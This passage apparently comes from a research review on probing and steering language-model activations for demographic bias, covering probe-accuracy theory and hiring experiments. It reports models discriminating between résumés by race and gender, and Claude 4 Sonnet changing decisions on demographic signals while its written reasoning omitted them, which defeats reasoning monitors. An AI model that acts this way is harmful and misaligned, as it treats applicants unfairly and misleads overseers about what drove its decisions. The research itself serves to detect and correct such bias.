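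0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, turn this observation into a general theory. Their main formula gives the highest AUROC that any probe can reach:

best AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here α is the share of texts that contain demographic evidence. The class separation s is the distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the spread within each group. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

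The three terms cover the possible cases when a tester draws one text with each label: both texts contain evidence, only one does, or neither does. In the last case, the probe performs at chance. The formula assumes that texts without evidence lie midway between the two groups. When s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on α.

| Texts with demographic evidence | Best accuracy | Best AUROC |
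|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.755 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.595 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 0.549 |

Sample size determines whether an auditor can distinguish such scores from chance. With well-separated groups, even an ideal probe has only about an even chance of passing a standard significance test when

α ≈ 1.645 / √(3n)

where n is the number of test texts. This gives 9.5% for 100 texts, 5.5% for 300 and 3% for 1,000. On artificial data, trained probes needed two to two and a half times as much evidence as this ideal. Below the limit, Hai and Li argue, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

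The theory also covers the dimension and curvature of the data. The dimension is the number of independent ways in which the activations of texts with demographic evidence vary, and a probe needs more training examples when the dimension is higher. Curvature matters because a linear probe depends on straight-line distances, which are shorter than distances along a curved surface. Two points on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 km apart along the surface but only about 12,700 km apart through the middle. Similarly, if activations lie on a sphere of curvature κ, the straight-line distance between two groups cannot exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ.

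Hai and Li first tested the theory on artificial data with known properties, where the AUROC formula was accurate to within 0.006. They then tested it on six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a term such as "man" or "woman", and 680 neutral sentences with random labels.

When every sentence contained such a term, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% of 300 sentences contained one, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the theoretical maximum of 0.755. The formula's predictions across nine values of α had a median average error of 0.015, without any fitting to those results. The dimension was only about 4 to 7. The evidence on curvature is weaker because the researchers could measure it only roughly in real models.

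More complex probes didn't help. Neural-network probes scored a median of 0.015 lower than linear ones, and another type of nonlinear probe scored 0.068 lower. This fits the theory, because no classifier can use evidence that the text doesn't contain. However, five of the six models were versions of BERT (2018) or GPT-2 (2019), and the largest model had seven billion parameters.

### Why a perfect score does not show biased behaviour

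The labels in this study record which group a sentence mentions, so its "bias probes" test for the first of the four targets. A model that could not distinguish "man" from "woman" would make mistakes with pronouns, so a perfect score is a sign of competence. The score also doesn't measure how strongly a model encodes gender, because any separation above 4 gives an AUROC of at least 0.997. GPT-2 XL had a separation of about 19 for gender and Qwen 2.5 7B about 8, yet both scored 1.000.

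A gender probe can also react to text that never mentions gender. Hai and Li applied a probe trained only on sentences that state a gender to 160 of their neutral sentences about 16 occupations. The probe distinguished male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. A monitor for references to gender could therefore raise a false alarm on a gender-neutral sentence about a nurse. This result comes closer to the third target, a link between a group and a trait. But the occupation labels reflect actual employment figures, and a model can represent the fact that most nurses are women without treating a male nurse unfairly.

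*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model does not necessarily rely on a property that can be predicted from its activations. Researchers can test for reliance by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares prompts written in language associated with women or with men. Replacing one prompt's activations with the other's had the largest effect in the early layers, where probes also detected the difference best. The paper treats this agreement as a sign that what the probes detect affects the model's output. However, replacing an entire early layer's activations is nearly the same as replacing the prompt, so the result does not isolate the gender signal.

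In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) separate a signal inside the model from its effect on behaviour. They built a mean-difference direction from statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and novices. They then asked three small open models work-related questions from 20 occupations, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". For each question, they measured how far the activations lay along the direction.

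The expertise scores varied with race, gender and income, while the reading level of the answers varied with income but was largely unaffected by race or gender. The scores did not follow a consistent stereotype. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, gave high scores to users who described themselves as low-income, Black or Hispanic. The paper is unclear about whether the differences by race and gender are statistically significant.

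In a second experiment, the models made hiring decisions on 111 IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but they changed a great deal when Fuentes and Mueller moved the activations along the expertise direction.

| Model | Hired, expertise lowered | Hired, no change | Hired, expertise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
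| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A signal can therefore influence decisions when researchers amplify it strongly but have no visible effect at its natural strength. Suppose candidates' overall scores are spread evenly over 10 points and a name shifts the score by 0.1. Only one candidate in 100 is close enough to the cut-off for the name to change the decision, so a test with 111 résumés could easily miss the effect. The label "expertise" is also doubtful for Llama, where rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones.

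### Equalising associations in Fairness Mediator

In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) target the third meaning, an association between a group and a trait. For each attribute, such as religion, they had ChatGPT list up to 100 stereotyped concepts and write ten sentences about each. They cut each sentence off just before the name of a group, as in "The violence was carried out by a", and ran it through the model. At the last token, they recorded each layer's activations and the probability the model gave each group as the next word. They then trained a small neural network to predict those probabilities from the activations.

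The labels come from the model's own output, so nobody has to judge whether a text is biased. But the probe reads the activations at the token where the model is about to choose its next word, so accurate predictions are unsurprising and give little evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The researchers' more informative test is to change the activations and observe the effect.

If the probe predicts 60% for "Muslim", 20% for "Christian" and 20% for "Jew", the method adjusts the activations in small steps until the three predictions are roughly equal, then lets the model continue. Xiao and colleagues tested it on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions come with enough context to answer them, and for the rest the right answer is that nobody can tell. Across nine attributes, average bias scores fell by up to 84% when the context was sufficient and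 by up to 80% when it was not. Preparing the method took about two minutes, compared with 15 hours for the most effective alternative, which retrains the model.

The improvement on BBQ is good evidence that the models use these associations when they answer, because the researchers built the probes from sentences outside BBQ. It doesn't show that the probes would make good monitors. Equal probabilities are a sensible target for "violence" but not for a sentence about who prays at a mosque, so someone still has to decide which associations are unfair.

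### Detecting biased answers

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors of biased answers on BBQ questions about age, disability, gender and nationality. The paper's own method groups sparse autoencoder features by function and combines the groups' activity. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that gave it. The table gives average AUROCs.

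| Detector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Perplexity | 0.883 | 0.733 |
| Attention patterns | 0.534 | 0.569 |

An ordinary probe on the model's activations did almost as well as the much more elaborate method. But the task may have been easy. All the detectors judged completed answers, and on BBQ the fair answer is often that the context doesn't give enough information, while the biased answer names a person from the stereotyped group. A probe could score very well just by recognising which kind of answer the model gave, and a text search might do the same. These results don't show whether the probe would flag the teacher's text about girls and maths. Testing that would require matched pairs of texts that quote the same stereotype, one to endorse it and the other to condemn it.

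Sun and colleagues also changed the activations of the feature groups that differed most between fair and biased answers. On the smaller model, the share of unbiased answers rose from 58.3% to 84.5%. On the larger model, the average share across the four subjects stayed at about 87%, and the share for disability fell from 88.4% to 84.8%. The larger model had less bias to remove, but the result also shows that nearly perfect detection does not guarantee a useful correction.

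### Removing race and gender signals from hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that models use demographic signals. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. In a simple test, the models treated racial and gender groups almost equally. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. A model that passes a simple behavioural test can therefore still discriminate in use, which is one reason to examine its activations.

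Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender by comparing average activations on a separate set of artificial texts. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

h′ = h − (u · h − m) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along u. If those averages are 5 and 1, m is 3, and every activation's reading along u is set to 3. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers made this change at every token and in every layer.

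In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. Since removing the signal removed most of the gap, the models must have been using it, or something closely tied to it. In Ghosh's experiment on truth directions, by contrast, the models' answers changed little. Removing the bias signal also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the models but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

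When the résumés had no names but mentioned a college, models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The same directions, learned from names that signal race, reduced this gap too. A college can signal more than race, but this result suggests that race probably accounts for much of the gap.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed every case. A probe for race could not have singled them out either, because it would fire on any résumé that signals race, whether or not the signal affected the decision. An operator could instead run each application twice, once normally and once with the race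 direction removed from the model's activations, and review those where the decision changes.

That depends on finding the right direction, which can be hard. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two models, with two and three billion parameters, that decided on invented college and job applications. One of them, Gemma, admitted 26% more White than Black applicants. The researchers looked for a part of the activation that they could copy from one applicant to another to change the decision as a new name would. Copying this part gave the same decision as changing the name in 74% to 85% of cases.

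Averaging that part across applicants cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. A race direction found in the admissions task also helped in hiring, but it could fail when the researchers changed the prompt format or stated the applicant's race outright. Karvonen and Marks had more success across formats, perhaps because they used larger models and changed every layer. A company would still need to test a race direction on its own prompts.

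A probe for race also can't show which race a model favours, even if it detects race perfectly from the model's activations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as résumé screeners, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026.
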